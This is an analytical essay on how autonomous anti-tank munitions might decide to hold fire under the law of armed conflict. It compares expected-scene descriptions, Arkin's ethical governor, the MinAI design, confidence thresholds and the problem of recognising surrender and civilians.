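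Planners may also have taken the pictures with a different sensor from the weapon's. In an infrared image, a warm engine stands out, but a painted marking may disappear, and a person may be hard to see around midday, when the sand can be about as warm as they are. The reviewer should ask whether the people and objects of concern show up in both kinds of image at the hour of the attack.

The expected scene has to extend beyond the place where the weapon would strike. A check that extends only 200 metres along the road gives 12 seconds' notice of a bus approaching at 60 km/h. Planners should be able to explain why they set the boundary where they did.

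### A list of objects and people

Planners can instead write down what should and should not be in the scene. For the desert road, the list might specify one or more tanks, no other vehicles, no people outside a vehicle and no buildings. It would leave out irrelevant details such as the colour of the sand. A lawyer can also read such a list and object to it, which is difficult with a folder of photographs.

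Planners can easily forget to list things that *should* be present. If they expect no civilian traffic because a road is blocked at each end, the list should include both roadblocks. If one is missing, the planners no longer have that reason to expect an empty road, even if the road is still empty.

Planners can meet Moyes's objection that lists leave things out by counting anything they have not expressly permitted as a difference. This may be less safe in practice than it sounds, because many recognition programs search only for the categories they have learned. A program that has learned cars, lorries and buses may report nothing when a donkey cart comes into view, leaving the weapon with no unlisted object to react to. A reviewer should find out whether the rule covers every unlisted object or only those the software can identify.

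A list can go out of date even if no new photograph shows a change. A report that families have started to leave the next town should make planners revise "no people outside a vehicle" immediately, so the reviewer should ask who receives such reports and whether those people can still reach the weapon. An ambulance with a red cross on its roof may look like an ordinary van from the side, or to an infrared sensor if the cross does not show in infrared. Seasonal entries need dates, because "no tents" may be a sound expectation in August and a poor one in March. The reviewer should check that the list covers enough categories as well as the whole area. If it has an entry for adults standing up, the reviewer should ask about children and about people lying down.

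### A statistical summary of normal activity

The third kind of description is based on the pattern of life. The weapon receives a summary of what observers usually recorded at the site, such as how many vehicles passed each hour and how many people were on foot. It compares what it detects with the usual range.

This can pick up changes that the other two would miss. Ten vehicles an hour may be ordinary, but ten parked together may mean a wedding or a breakdown. An unusually empty road may also mean that local people have learned something the planners have not.

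Normal civilian activity can make an attack unlawful. Suppose a bus uses the road beside a targeted tank every other afternoon, so the chance of seeing it on any given afternoon is about one half. A rule that holds fire only for events with less than a one-in-twenty chance would treat the bus as normal, and the munition would strike the tank with the passengers beside it. A better record of civilian life would lead the rule to accept more civilians as normal. A summary of expected activity is therefore more useful for choosing when to launch than for deciding whether to strike. If a hold-fire rule does use such a summary, it should not disregard civilians because their presence was expected.

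Short records are another weakness. Suppose civilians use a road on one day in three, at random. Observers who watch for a week still have about a 6 per cent chance of seeing nobody, since (2/3)^7 ≈ 0.06. If civilians use the road on only one day in ten, observers who watch for thirty days have about a 4 per cent chance of missing them. Real traffic is less random, which can make the problem worse because a week of observation includes only one day of a weekly market and may miss a monthly market entirely.

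To judge the record's age, the reviewer asks whether it predates an event that changed people's habits, such as an offensive or a bridge closure. Season matters more here than for a photograph, because it takes a full year to observe each season once. The viewing angle affects the counts, since an aircraft overhead can count vehicles but not their passengers, and may miss people walking under trees. If the munition observes the road from a different angle, its counts may differ from the record even though nothing on the road has changed. Limited sensors and gaps in coverage can produce false zeros in the record. A daylight camera, for example, produces no observations at night, so somebody has to make sure that the summary records those hours as unknown rather than empty.

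People also have to interpret the observations before summarising them. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, a helicopter crew aimed at a convoy, believing they were preventing an attack they expected. If analysts had recorded the girls in a pattern of life as armed men who come to the field each morning, the girls' presence there would have matched the summary. The check only detects changes from the planners' account, so it misses errors that were in the account from the start.

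### Facts that do not appear in a picture

A camera can record that a bus is present, how large it is, where it is and whether it is moving, but it cannot directly record who is inside a building or why a truck is moving. The ICRC's 2014 paper similarly distinguishes quantitative data, such as an object's dimensions, from judgements that depend on context.

That paper's description of target recognition as rudimentary even for simple objects is out of date, because software has since become far better at interpreting images. Better software can also make good guesses about things it cannot observe, for example that a bus with its lights on at a stop probably has passengers. But some of the problem lies in the data. Suppose two covered trucks look identical to every sensor on the munition, but one carries shells and the other carries a family. Any fixed rule must produce the same output from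 the same data, so the weapon will treat both trucks alike, and if only one may lawfully be hit, it will be wrong about one of them. Only more information can distinguish them, such as an earlier observation of somebody loading one of the trucks. Planners may include that observation in the expected scene, but it is then an inference about the present and needs a date, like everything else in the scene.

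Military facts can be just as hard to observe. The 2014 paper gives the example of a tank about to fire. Civilian losses that would be acceptable in an attack on that tank might be excessive if it posed no immediate threat. A sensor may show the turret turning but not the crew's orders.

Surrender is harder still, because it depends on a person's intention. The paper quotes Boothby's view that a decision that is difficult for a pilot becomes "unlikely bordering on impossible" for an autonomous weapon. He concluded that using a weapon that makes it virtually impossible to respect a surrender would be unlawful, unless the rule on surrender is clearly irrelevant to the mission. That exception might cover an attack on an unmanned radar, but it is hard to see how it could cover an attack on crewed tanks.

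Planners can sometimes replace a fact that the weapon cannot observe with one that it can. Instead of "the crew is not surrendering", the scene could specify that nobody is outside the tank. The weapon would then also hold fire when a crew has climbed out to repair a track, so unneeded holds become more likely, and the change would not protect a crew that tries to surrender from inside. Still, a reviewer can test whether a weapon detects people outside a tank, and it's much less clear how anyone would test whether it detects an intention. For every statement in an expected scene, the reviewer should therefore ask what the sensor would have to record for the statement to be false. For "the barrier at the junction is down", it would have to record a raised barrier, but there is no clear answer for "the road is closed to civilians".

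### The three descriptions on the desert road

The table shows each kind of description applied to the munition over the road, assuming the software works as intended. Testing is needed to check that it does.

| Change | Reference images | List | Statistical summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sandstorm hides the verge | Register a very large difference | Registers nothing, unless clear visibility is on the list | May register a quiet afternoon |
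| The regular bus stops beside the tank | Register a small difference | Registers an extra vehicle | May treat the bus as normal |
| The crew climbs out to surrender | Register a very small difference | Registers people outside a vehicle, but not their intention | Registers people where there are usually none |
| A roadblock disappears | Register it if it was in the picture | Registers it if planners listed it | Registers nothing until traffic picks up |
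| A family gets into a parked lorry that was there already, before the munition arrives | Register nothing | Registers nothing if the lorry is a permitted object | Registers nothing |
| The tank loses its military importance | Register nothing | Registers nothing | Registers nothing |

The sandstorm is the most dangerous case for a list. The munition detects no bus and no people, which matches the list, but it would detect none even if forty passengers were standing in the dust. Reference images help because the weapon can be required to detect things that ought to be visible, such as the edge of the road and a particular rock, before a failure to detect civilians counts as evidence that none are there. Detecting those things doesn't prove that a person would be visible too, since a rock can be much larger than a person.

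The lorry shows a limit that all three share. Its outside has not changed, so the planners can guard against this only by leaving the lorry off the list of permitted objects or keeping the munition away from it.

Planners could combine all three descriptions, using statistics to choose the hours, images to confirm the place and the visibility, and a list to express the legal concerns. But if any one of the three could stop the attack, the weapon would hold fire unnecessarily more often than with one description alone. If each needlessly stopped 10 per cent of lawful attacks, independently of the others, together they would stop 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent.

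## Deciding which differences should stop an attack

The scene a weapon observes will always differ slightly from the one planners described, so someone has to decide beforehand which differences matter. The size of a difference is a poor guide, as the sandstorm and the surrendering crew show. At a resolution of one pixel per metre, overnight snow can change all 40,000 pixels in an image of a 200-metre square, but a tank parked in snow is as lawful a target as one parked on sand. A white cloth half a metre square fills only a quarter of one pixel, but the attack may have to stop if a crew member is holding it up.

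Visual and legal differences don't always match, because a sensor records light or heat, while the rules on attacks concern who is present, what they are doing and what a strike would do to them. The same few pixels of white cloth can have several legal meanings. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, attackers need not guess at hidden intentions. People who surrender have to show it, for example by laying down their weapons and raising their hands. A white flag may protect a crew that has stopped fighting, but it does not automatically protect one that is still shooting. On a washing line, the cloth doesn't signal surrender, but it suggests that a family lives nearby, which the planners would also want to know.

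Position matters too. A bus with forty passengers could make the strike unlawful if it is ten metres from the tank, but at 400 metres it may be beyond the reach of the blast, even though it looks much the same in both places.

Snow and smoke, like the sandstorm, matter mainly because of what they can hide. A rule can make the attack depend on whether the munition can still establish the facts the planners relied on, rather than ignoring smoke or always holding fire for it. A reviewer can treat other differences the same way, by asking which facts in the planners' legal assessment, if any, each one could falsify or conceal. A change in the colour of the sand, for example, would not falsify or conceal any of them.

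### Permission by stated conditions

One kind of hold-fire rule permits a strike only if every stated condition is met. A well-known example is the "ethical governor" designed by the American roboticist Ronald Arkin and named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. The governor is software placed between the part of a robot that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) demonstrates a prototype in simulation.

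Each time the robot proposes a strike, software turns the sensor data into simple statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility". The governor then checks four things:

1. The software has identified the target with enough confidence.
2. None of the listed prohibitions applies. These come from the law of war and from the rules of engagement, a military's own orders about when its forces may fire.
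3. At least one listed obligation to attack applies, such as an order to engage enemy convoys.
4. The robot can find a weapon and a release position for which the expected civilian harm is acceptable, given the importance of the target.

If any check fails, the robot doesn't fire. In logical form, the governor permits a strike only if

*D* and not (*F*₁ or *F*₂ or …) and (*O*₁ or *O*₂ or …) and *P*

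where *D* means that the target is identified, each *F* is a prohibition, each *O* is an obligation and *P* means that the civilian harm is acceptable.

This is less cautious than it looks, even though a strike needs positive grounds as well as the absence of a prohibition. Each *F* describes something that somebody thought to prohibit, so a situation that nobody described makes none of them true. In one simulated test, an unmanned aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The governor blocked the strike because the cemetery was classed as a cultural landmark and the soldiers were near it. If the same funeral had taken place in an unmarked field, that prohibition would not have applied, and the mourners' safety would have depended on the other checks.

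The design also assumes that the software can identify targets accurately and measure its own uncertainty. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, conceded that existing technology could not do this in most situations. They suggested that a robot too unsure of a target could act to get better information before deciding. Arkin told Hyman, a science and technology writer, that only the US Defense Department could say whether it meant to use the architecture.

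### Permission with listed exceptions

Two Australian researchers proposed something much simpler. In the design that Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, call MinAI, people choose the target and order the strike in the usual way. The weapon carries out the order unless it recognises a protected thing that the planners did not expect, such as a red cross, a protected site or a sign of surrender. The rule is

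ordered and not (*E*₁ or *E*₂ or …)

where each *E* is a listed exception. It works like the prohibitions in Arkin's governor without the other checks.

Galliott and Scholz see MinAI's simplicity as an advantage. Arkin's governor has to determine everything that is permissible, including what is proportionate, and they think this complexity leaves more room for fatal errors, particularly where interests conflict. A MinAI weapon can only cancel an attack that people have already ordered. If it recognises nothing, the attack goes ahead as it would have without MinAI. That is a strong argument for adding MinAI to existing guided weapons, as long as commanders don't order riskier attacks because they trust it.

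The argument is weaker for the munition over the desert road, because it selects its own tank instead of striking one that a person has chosen. In MinAI, a person has already judged the target in its surroundings, and the list of exceptions is a second safeguard. Without that judgement, the list would be the main protection for anyone nearby.

Even for ordered strikes, the list may be too short. Galliott and Scholz hope to prevent incidents such as a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses it. The train carries no red cross, a bridge is not usually a protected site and nobody on board is surrendering. The weapon would hold fire only if somebody had added passenger trains to the list, and people might not think to do that before such an incident happened.

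Soldiers could also exploit a list of protected signs by painting a red cross on a command post. The two researchers answer that the law forbids this as perfidy, and that militaries could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross. (Strictly, perfidy means abusing an enemy's trust in legal protection to kill, injure or capture them, but Additional Protocol I separately bans improper use of the emblem.) The researchers also limit the exception to *unexpected* signs, so that people can deal with a known fake before the attack. This is reasonable for a sign that has been there for a week, but a weapon already in flight would still have to hold fire for a new one.

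A rule to hold fire whenever the weapon sees anything unexpected is even easier to exploit. An enemy could stop an attack by hiding a tank under a tarpaulin, which is ordinary, lawful camouflage. The attacker would lose a lawful strike, but the tarpaulin would put no civilian at risk.

### A situation that nobody foresaw

Suppose a water tanker has broken down beside the tank and villagers are queueing at it with jerrycans. The planners never considered this. No protected emblem or site is present and nobody is surrendering, so a rule that stops the attack only for listed exceptions lets the munition strike.

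Arkin's governor might do better. No listed prohibition applies and there is an order to attack tanks, so the outcome depends on the estimate of civilian harm. The governor will probably block the strike if the software detects the villagers and classifies them as civilians, but not if the tanker hides them or the software misclassifies them as soldiers.

An expected-scene rule can be stricter than either design by permitting a strike only if the munition finds the tank, the road and no other sizeable object. It doesn't need a category for water queues, because the tanker alone would stop the attack. But it would also needlessly stop a lawful strike if the wind blew an empty billboard onto the verge. The governor and the list of exceptions would both allow that strike.

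When something unforeseen happens, a rule with listed exceptions tends to miss a change that should stop the attack, while a rule with strict conditions tends to hold fire unnecessarily. No list of situations is complete, so a reviewer needs to know which of these errors a rule is likely to make. For a weapon that chooses its own targets, holding fire is the safer default because missing a change is the more serious error in law.

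Smoke can test whether a rule permits or stops a strike by default. Suppose the software can answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". Under the rule "strike unless there is a red cross", an unknown answer permits the strike. Under "strike only if the ground around the tank is visible and empty", it stops the strike. "Strike only if no people are detected" works like an exception, though it is worded as a condition, because smoke that hides people also satisfies it. The reviewer has to check the exact wording and whether the software distinguishes "no" from "unknown".

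Planners can also combine the designs by setting strict conditions for the surroundings in general and listing a few exceptions for small but legally decisive signs, such as raised hands beside the tank. A general comparison of the scene could easily miss these signs.

### How much doubt to permit

Sensor data rarely identifies an object with certainty. The software may classify one object as probably a tank and the shape beside it as probably a rock. If the weapon held fire whenever there was any doubt, it would almost never strike, so someone has to choose how much doubt to allow.

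In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher, two lawyers at the US Naval War College, argue that this can be done. The law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but they read this presumption as barring an attack only when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances hesitate. Such an attacker would consider the available information, the danger to friendly forces, the value of the target and the chance of another opportunity. Schmitt has since defended a similar position in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, on changes to the Pentagon's law of war manual.

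To build this into an autonomous weapon, engineers would assign values to what its sensors detect. The likelihood that a person is a lawful target would fall sharply if the person is the size of a child and rise if the person fires a weapon. The autonomous weapon would hold fire whenever the likelihood was below a set limit. Schmitt and Thurnher concede that this software would be very difficult to develop.

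They describe several points at which people could set the limit. If engineers fix it during development, commanders may use the weapon only where that limit is reasonable. In their view, more doubt is acceptable on a busy battlefield than in a quiet area. A better weapon would let the commander adjust the limit before launch, or remotely during the mission, for example after reports of displaced civilians. Future weapons might adjust it themselves according to programmed factors, such as by allowing more doubt about vehicles approaching friendly forces.

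They treat civilian harm in a similar way. A commander could decide that destroying a tank during intense fighting generally justifies one expected civilian death, and the weapon would hold fire if its estimate was higher. If destroying a tank no longer justified even one death, the commander would have to lower the limit or use something else. The munition over the road cannot count the passengers on a bus, so a limit of one would in practice mean holding fire whenever a bus is within range of the blast.

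On this account, people rather than the machine make the legal judgement, first when they choose the values and again when they launch the weapon. The values only determine when the weapon stops or asks for guidance. Schmitt and Thurnher compare the values to rules of engagement, which are often stricter than the law, and they expect militaries to be especially strict when nobody is supervising the weapon. Distinguishing law from policy is useful for reviewers. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* gives the example of a group of fighters who are all lawful targets. A military may choose to wait until it is almost certain that one particular person is among them, but the law of armed conflict doesn't require it to wait.

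The most practical problem with setting a limit on doubt in advance is that the weapon's figure may be wrong. Suppose that only 80 per cent of the objects the software rates as 95 per cent likely to be tanks really are tanks. A commander who sets the limit at 95 per cent has then unknowingly accepted a likelihood closer to 80. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* points out that a system trained on artificial data may perform differently in a new environment, and that one that keeps learning after activation may change its own behaviour. If it does, the evidence the commander used to choose the limit no longer describes the weapon.

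Small doubts also add up. Suppose five shapes near the tank each have a 95 per cent chance of being a rock and a 5 per cent chance of being a person. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is a person is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Because a limit that looks strict for each shape can allow this much risk across the scene, the weapon needs a limit for the surroundings as a whole, separate from the one for the target.

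A single confidence figure also leaves out much of what makes a reasonable attacker hesitate. With the same 90 per cent confidence, a commander might fire at a tank that is shelling a village but wait if the tank is parked and will still be there in an hour. In a later article, *Uncertainty in the law of targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) themselves question the tendency to treat the required certainty as one particular threshold. Adjustable limits help only if they are adjusted based on the right facts. For example, vehicles approaching friendly forces may be attacking, or they may be carrying families who hope the army will protect them.

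A pre-set limit may still be lawful if the circumstances are narrow enough for one limit to be reasonable in all of them. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of a tank formation in remote desert, where even a weapon that cannot recognise civilians could be lawful. They contrast this with a road that carries both military and civilian traffic. A desert road could resemble either case, depending on who uses it that day.

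### A worked example with 1,000 encounters

To compare settings, take an illustrative case with invented numbers. The munition finds something that matches its target profile 1,000 times, in many separate missions. In 50 of these encounters the scene has changed in a way that makes the attack unlawful, and in the other 950 the attack would be lawful. Three settings of the scene check give these results:

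- The looser setting catches 60 per cent of the unlawful cases and holds fire in 4 per cent of the lawful ones.
- The middle setting catches 90 per cent and holds in 20 per cent.
- The stricter setting catches 98 per cent and holds in 50 per cent.

| Setting | Missed changes | Unneeded holds | Lawful strikes | Share of strikes that are unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 50 | 0 | 950 | 5.0% |
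| Looser | 20 | 38 | 912 | 2.1% |
| Middle | 5 | 190 | 760 | 0.7% |
| Stricter | 1 | 475 | 475 | 0.2% |

The last column shows missed changes as a share of all strikes, which for the middle setting is 5 / (5 + 760), or about 0.7 per cent.

Each further gain in safety requires more unneeded holds than the one before. Moving from the looser to the middle setting prevents 15 unlawful strikes and adds 152 unneeded holds, or about 10 per strike prevented. Moving from the middle to the stricter setting prevents only 4 more strikes and adds 285 holds, or about 71 per strike prevented. Someone who thinks one unlawful strike is as bad as 30 unneeded holds would choose the middle setting, and someone who thinks it is as bad as 100 would choose the stricter one. Above 475, it would be better not to launch at all.

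Neither the table nor the law sets that figure. The proportionality rule applies to each attack, so a commander can't excuse an unlawful strike on a bus by pointing to hundreds of lawful strikes elsewhere. The calculation is still worth doing, because anyone who picks a setting has implicitly picked a range for the figure and ought to be able to defend it.

The percentages also depend on where the army uses the weapon. At the middle setting, if only 5 of the 1,000 attacks have become unlawful, the check should miss 0.5 of them on average, and fewer than 0.1 per cent of strikes are unlawful. If families are fleeing along the road and 500 attacks have become unlawful, the check misses 50 of them and lets 400 lawful strikes go ahead, so 11 per cent of strikes are unlawful. These figures assume that the check works equally well in both places, but a detector tested on stationary buses may do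 much worse with people on foot. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects to treating reliability as a simple measure that anyone can easily derive.

### Harm, military need and alternatives

Counting missed changes treats them all as equal. The 20 changes that the looser setting misses might lead the munition to damage wells and power lines, while the one that the stricter setting misses might lead it to kill forty bus passengers. A reviewer therefore needs to know which changes a setting misses as well as how many, and might reasonably require a much higher catch rate for people than for objects.

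The harm done by an unneeded hold depends on the military need. Suppose the army has to destroy one tank and the munition is likely to find four. Under the stricter setting, which has a 50 per cent chance of holding in each lawful encounter, the chance of at least one strike is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent, if the holds are independent. They may not be, because one dust storm could cause all four. With only one tank to find, the chance is 50 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the middle setting. If that tank is firing on friendly troops, more of them could die because of the difference. But an unmanned munition does not have to protect itself. Schmitt and Thurnher note that this can let a weapon wait for better evidence where soldiers might feel they had to shoot, so one common reason for tolerating doubt is weaker here.

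*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* similarly argues that if failure could lead to calamity, the need may justify using a weapon with serious limitations, and that the right test is whether the weapon is predictable enough for the particular mission. That seems right, but the duty to verify the target remains even when the need is urgent. Urgency affects what is feasible and how much incidental harm is acceptable.

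Attackers must choose feasible means that minimise civilian harm, so the available alternatives matter just as much. Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that an autonomous weapon is lawful only if it can achieve something that no other readily available weapon could achieve with less civilian harm. The same reasoning should apply to two settings of one munition. If the stricter setting would achieve the military aim just as well, it's hard to see how an army could justify the looser one.

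The comparison can also favour an imperfect machine. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* gives the example of an enemy headquarters so important that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. Five to ten civilians work inside. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would recognise soldiers by their uniforms but might mistake a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, and the attackers expect it to kill three to five civilians. The article concludes that choosing the bomb would be unlawful because the drone is expected to kill fewer civilians.

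One objection is that the drone aims at those civilians, whereas the bomb kills them incidentally. The article replies that the attackers direct both weapons at the headquarters. That reply is less convincing if the duty to verify applies to each person the drone shoots at, as Sari's reading of the law suggests. The argument applies more easily to passengers on a bus beside a tank, whose deaths would be incidental to an attack on a lawful target, than to a crew that has surrendered. Even if the drone compared favourably with other weapons, that would not make a strike on the crew lawful if the attackers should have recognised the surrender.

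Finally, an unneeded hold may not be entirely a loss. In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), the legal scholars Shany and Shereshevsky suggest that even strictly lawful use of autonomous weapons could conflict with the humanitarian ethos behind the law. Soldiers sometimes spare an enemy whom they could lawfully kill. If a munition holds fire because a tank crew is eating beside the road, it gives up a lawful attack, which appears in the table as an error. The army may also consider it an error, particularly if the same tank fires on its troops the next morning, but the hold spared the crew's lives that day.

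## Why lawful situations cannot all be listed in advance

The planners had not foreseen villagers queueing at a broken-down water tanker. They could add water queues to their list, but three separate difficulties would keep it incomplete however many such corrections they made. A scene's features combine into more cases than anyone can check one by one. Some legal categories depend on people's purposes, which a list of visible features leaves out. And an enemy that learns the rule will change its behaviour. Debates about autonomous weapons often treat these difficulties as a single problem, although a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

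### Too many combinations

Suppose planners describe the desert road with 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether there is a bus, whether anyone is on foot within 50 metres of the tank and whether the tank's hatches are open. Each feature doubles the number of possible scenes, so 20 features give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. A lawyer spending one minute on each, working eight hours a day for 220 days a year, would need about ten years to review them all.

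This is the least serious difficulty, because a rule doesn't have to mention each scene separately. The rule "Hold fire if anyone is on foot within 50 metres" covers half of the million scenes. "Strike only if all 20 features are as expected" permits a strike in one scene and forbids it in the other 1,048,575.

Short rules work poorly when one feature changes the meaning of another. A soldier with a rifle beside the tank is normally a lawful target, but not after putting the rifle down and raising both hands. The case is harder still if other soldiers keep firing from behind that soldier. Even so, if no legal answer depended on more than three features at once, reviewers could work through all 1,140 possible groups of three, though it would be tedious.

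The calculation also assumes that the planners know which 20 features matter, but they had no feature for a water queue. At best, their software would record the queue as a large vehicle and some people on foot, which might not be enough to stop the strike.

### Categories that depend on purpose

In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller break down the decision not to attack a parked truck full of building supplies into four steps. The attacker has to identify it as a vehicle, then a truck, then a civilian truck, and finally one carrying supplies for civilian building work rather than, say, ammunition. A good camera and good software may be enough for the first three steps. The fourth depends on the cargo and its destination, because the same cement could be for a school or a bunker.

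If an army requisitions the truck, its status can change from one trip to the next, like that of the requisitioned bus. The ICRC says that the conditions under which civilian objects become targets "can vary infinitely".

The same problem arises with people. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and whether they are doing so may depend on their motive. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian steals weapons from a military base during a war. A thief who wants to sell them is still protected, but one who is taking them to the other side is directly participating, so soldiers may attack that person during the theft. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* adds the examples of lookouts, people who call in mortar fire by mobile phone, and people who carry supplies to fighting units. All of them can be direct participants and can be hard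 to detect.

The munition over the road is searching for tanks, but it still matters whether nearby civilians are directly participating in hostilities, because planners count direct participants differently when they estimate incidental harm. Suppose three people in ordinary clothes are passing jerrycans up to a tank's crew. They may be refuelling the tank for an attack, or they may be villagers whom the crew has ordered to hand over their water.

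Better intelligence could sometimes help, but the anthropologist Suchman (2016) argues in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* that more information would not be enough. A machine that directs itself needs rules of the form "if these conditions hold, take this action", and its designers have to state the conditions without ambiguity, but the law does not supply them. Additional Protocol I essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and Suchman notes that the 1949 Geneva rules rely on common sense. Programmers cannot turn either into a test for recognising civilians.

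On this account, vagueness in military rules is useful. The people who write the rules cannot know the exact conditions of a future battle, so they count on soldiers to interpret the rules on the spot. A properly trained soldier can apply a loosely worded order sensibly in a situation its writer never imagined, but a program has only the conditions its designers gave it.

Suchman also takes up a distinction that the computer scientist David Parnas drew in the 1980s when he criticised an American missile defence programme. A program may carry out its specification perfectly in conditions to which the specification does not apply. For example, planners may write "no people outside a vehicle" to ensure that no civilians are near the tank. If a family is sheltering in a culvert under the road, the munition can correctly find nobody outside a vehicle and still kill the family.

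Winter (2020), a law lecturer at Newcastle University, based his argument in *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction* on the technology. He divided the task of distinction into observing, recognising and judging. He thought machines might already have surpassed people at the first two, but that their capacity for judgement based on awareness of the situation was still far more limited. He concluded that using autonomous weapons based on the technology of the time would be unlawful.

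That conclusion is too broad, since a weapon that shoots down incoming missiles at sea needs very little judgement about who is a civilian. It also depends on what machines could do in 2020, and they have since become much better at reasoning. Suchman's argument depends less on the technology of the time, because better software does not make the legal definition of a civilian any more precise. She limits it to human targets, including vehicles and buildings with people inside, so it covers a crewed tank. It does not cover defences that react to unambiguous signals from an unmanned device.

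But a hold-fire rule does not need a definition of a civilian. As with surrender, planners can substitute something the sensors can detect, such as any person near the tank. The munition would then hold fire for the people with the jerrycans, whatever they were doing, and for enemy infantry too. Planners can often avoid the second difficulty this way if they accept the unneeded holds.

### Opponents who learn the rule

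Automation has mostly succeeded where nobody is trying to defeat it. Suchman points out that opponents in combat work hard to discover what the other side assumes about their behaviour, and then to behave differently. The ICRC lists deception and spoofing among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

Much of what forces do to avoid attack is lawful, such as hiding a tank under a tarpaulin. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, considers a weapon that may attack only forces that are firing. Enemy troops would quickly learn to stop firing whenever it came within range, and they would do nothing wrong by stopping.

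Feigned surrender is unlawful, but a munition that always spared crews with raised hands would encourage it. A crew could climb out, wait for the munition to leave and drive on. Sincere surrender is also complicated, because the munition can't take prisoners. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, thinks that if a crew sincerely surrendered to it and no soldiers came to collect them, they might be entitled to rejoin the fight after a reasonable time. He worries that armies might then suspect a trick in every surrender to an autonomous weapon.

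Changes of this kind can ruin a rule that worked well in testing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 21 tank crews in every 1,000 signal surrender and 20 of them, about 95 per cent, mean it. Word then spreads that the munition spares anyone who signals, and another 179 crews begin to pretend, so only 20 signals in 200, or 10 per cent, are genuine. The software still recognises raised hands just as well, but the gesture has become poor evidence of surrender. If the munition continues to spare everyone who signals, 180 crews will escape by pretending, but if its users set it to ignore the signal, it will attack 20 crews who have really surrendered.

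An army can keep its rule secret for a while, but the enemy will notice which tanks survive. Each correction to the list gives the enemy something new to learn, so planners can never finish the list, however carefully they study the road.

### Recognising surrender

Surrender involves all three difficulties. According to Sparrow, people who surrender intend to stop fighting and place themselves under the enemy's control. They also intend the enemy to notice this, and to make it so plain that anyone who failed to notice would be negligent or unreasonable. When the intention is genuine, the signal itself ends the enemy's right to attack them.

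No treaty specifies how to signal surrender. The ICRC says there is no single, legally agreed method, and states disagree even about the white flag. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* reports that pilots can surrender by waggling their aircraft's wings, but Sparrow found no widely agreed way to surrender in air-to-air combat.

Tank crews have a clearer convention. According to Sparrow, they typically turn the turret to face backwards, open the hatches and place themselves on top of the tank or beside it. He thinks it plausible that machines could recognise this. But each sign can also have an ordinary explanation, and the same is true of much else that people do in a war:

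| What the sensors record | A meaning that protects the person | A meaning that does not |
|---|---|---|
| A tank's turret faces backwards | The crew is surrendering | The crew is watching for a threat behind it |
| The crew sits on top of the tank | The crew is surrendering | The crew is resting in the heat |
| A soldier crawls towards the enemy line | The soldier is badly wounded and wants to surrender | The soldier is advancing under cover |
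| A soldier lies still | The soldier is unconscious | The soldier is waiting in ambush |
| A man on a hill talks into a phone | He is calling his family | He is directing mortar fire |

A hold-fire rule can require all three signs that a tank crew is surrendering, or only one. If it requires all three, a crew whose turret has jammed cannot surrender to the munition. If one is enough, the munition will also spare many crews that have only opened their hatches for air. When nobody is watching the attack, the second rule is much safer for crews trying to surrender, but the enemy can exploit it more easily.

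States could try to shorten the list by changing the convention for how forces surrender. Sparrow considers radio beacons that would transmit an agreed surrender signal. Tanks and ships could carry them, but insurgents would probably not have them, and regular soldiers lose equipment. Beacons would solve the problem completely only if the rules let weapons ignore every other form of surrender. A crew with a broken beacon could then be attacked even while showing a white flag.

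*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the problem is easier than this, because soldiers who surrender have to do so clearly. It maintains that machines can reliably recognise patterns such as laying down arms and raising hands, and that some existing weapons already do. If so, software needs only to detect a clear signal, which effectively answers the claim that a machine has to read minds. The argument is less effective for feigned signals, or for crews whose signal is clear to a person but missing from the software's training.

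Additional Protocol I also protects people who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, including those too badly wounded to defend themselves. The article applies the Rendulic Rule, from a war crimes judgment after the Second World War, to this protection. Under that rule, courts judge commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time. An infantryman clearing a trench can see wounds and hear screams, but the pilot of a fast aircraft strafing it cannot, so the law requires less of the pilot. By the same logic, it would require less of a munition with a crude camera than of one with a very good one.

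Taken alone, this would allow an army to reduce its duties by buying worse cameras. The article guards against that by adding that a weapon's distance and sensors also determine where, when and how commanders may use it. The reviewer should therefore ask both what this weapon can recognise and what a weapon used for this mission ought to be able to recognise.

The time between launch and impact also matters. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to a torpedo, which may run for up to forty minutes. If the target ship surrenders during that time, its destruction is a tragedy, but the person who fired has done nothing wrong, provided the ship had given no sign of surrender at launch. Sparrow says such a weapon is on a tight leash. A weapon that searches a wide area for targets nobody has singled out is on a long leash, because nobody has considered whether the particular crew it finds has surrendered.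 The munition over the road is closer to the long-leash case. If attackers owe each crew a reasonable effort to find out whether it has surrendered, calculating before launch that surrenders are rare may not be enough.

The ICRC adds that weapons which target people and cannot recognise surrender or serious wounds may, depending on how an army uses them, violate the ban on fighting to leave no survivors. The danger is greatest when an army uses them in swarms. Anti-tank munitions do not target people in the same sense, but large numbers of them that never spared a crew would raise much the same concern.

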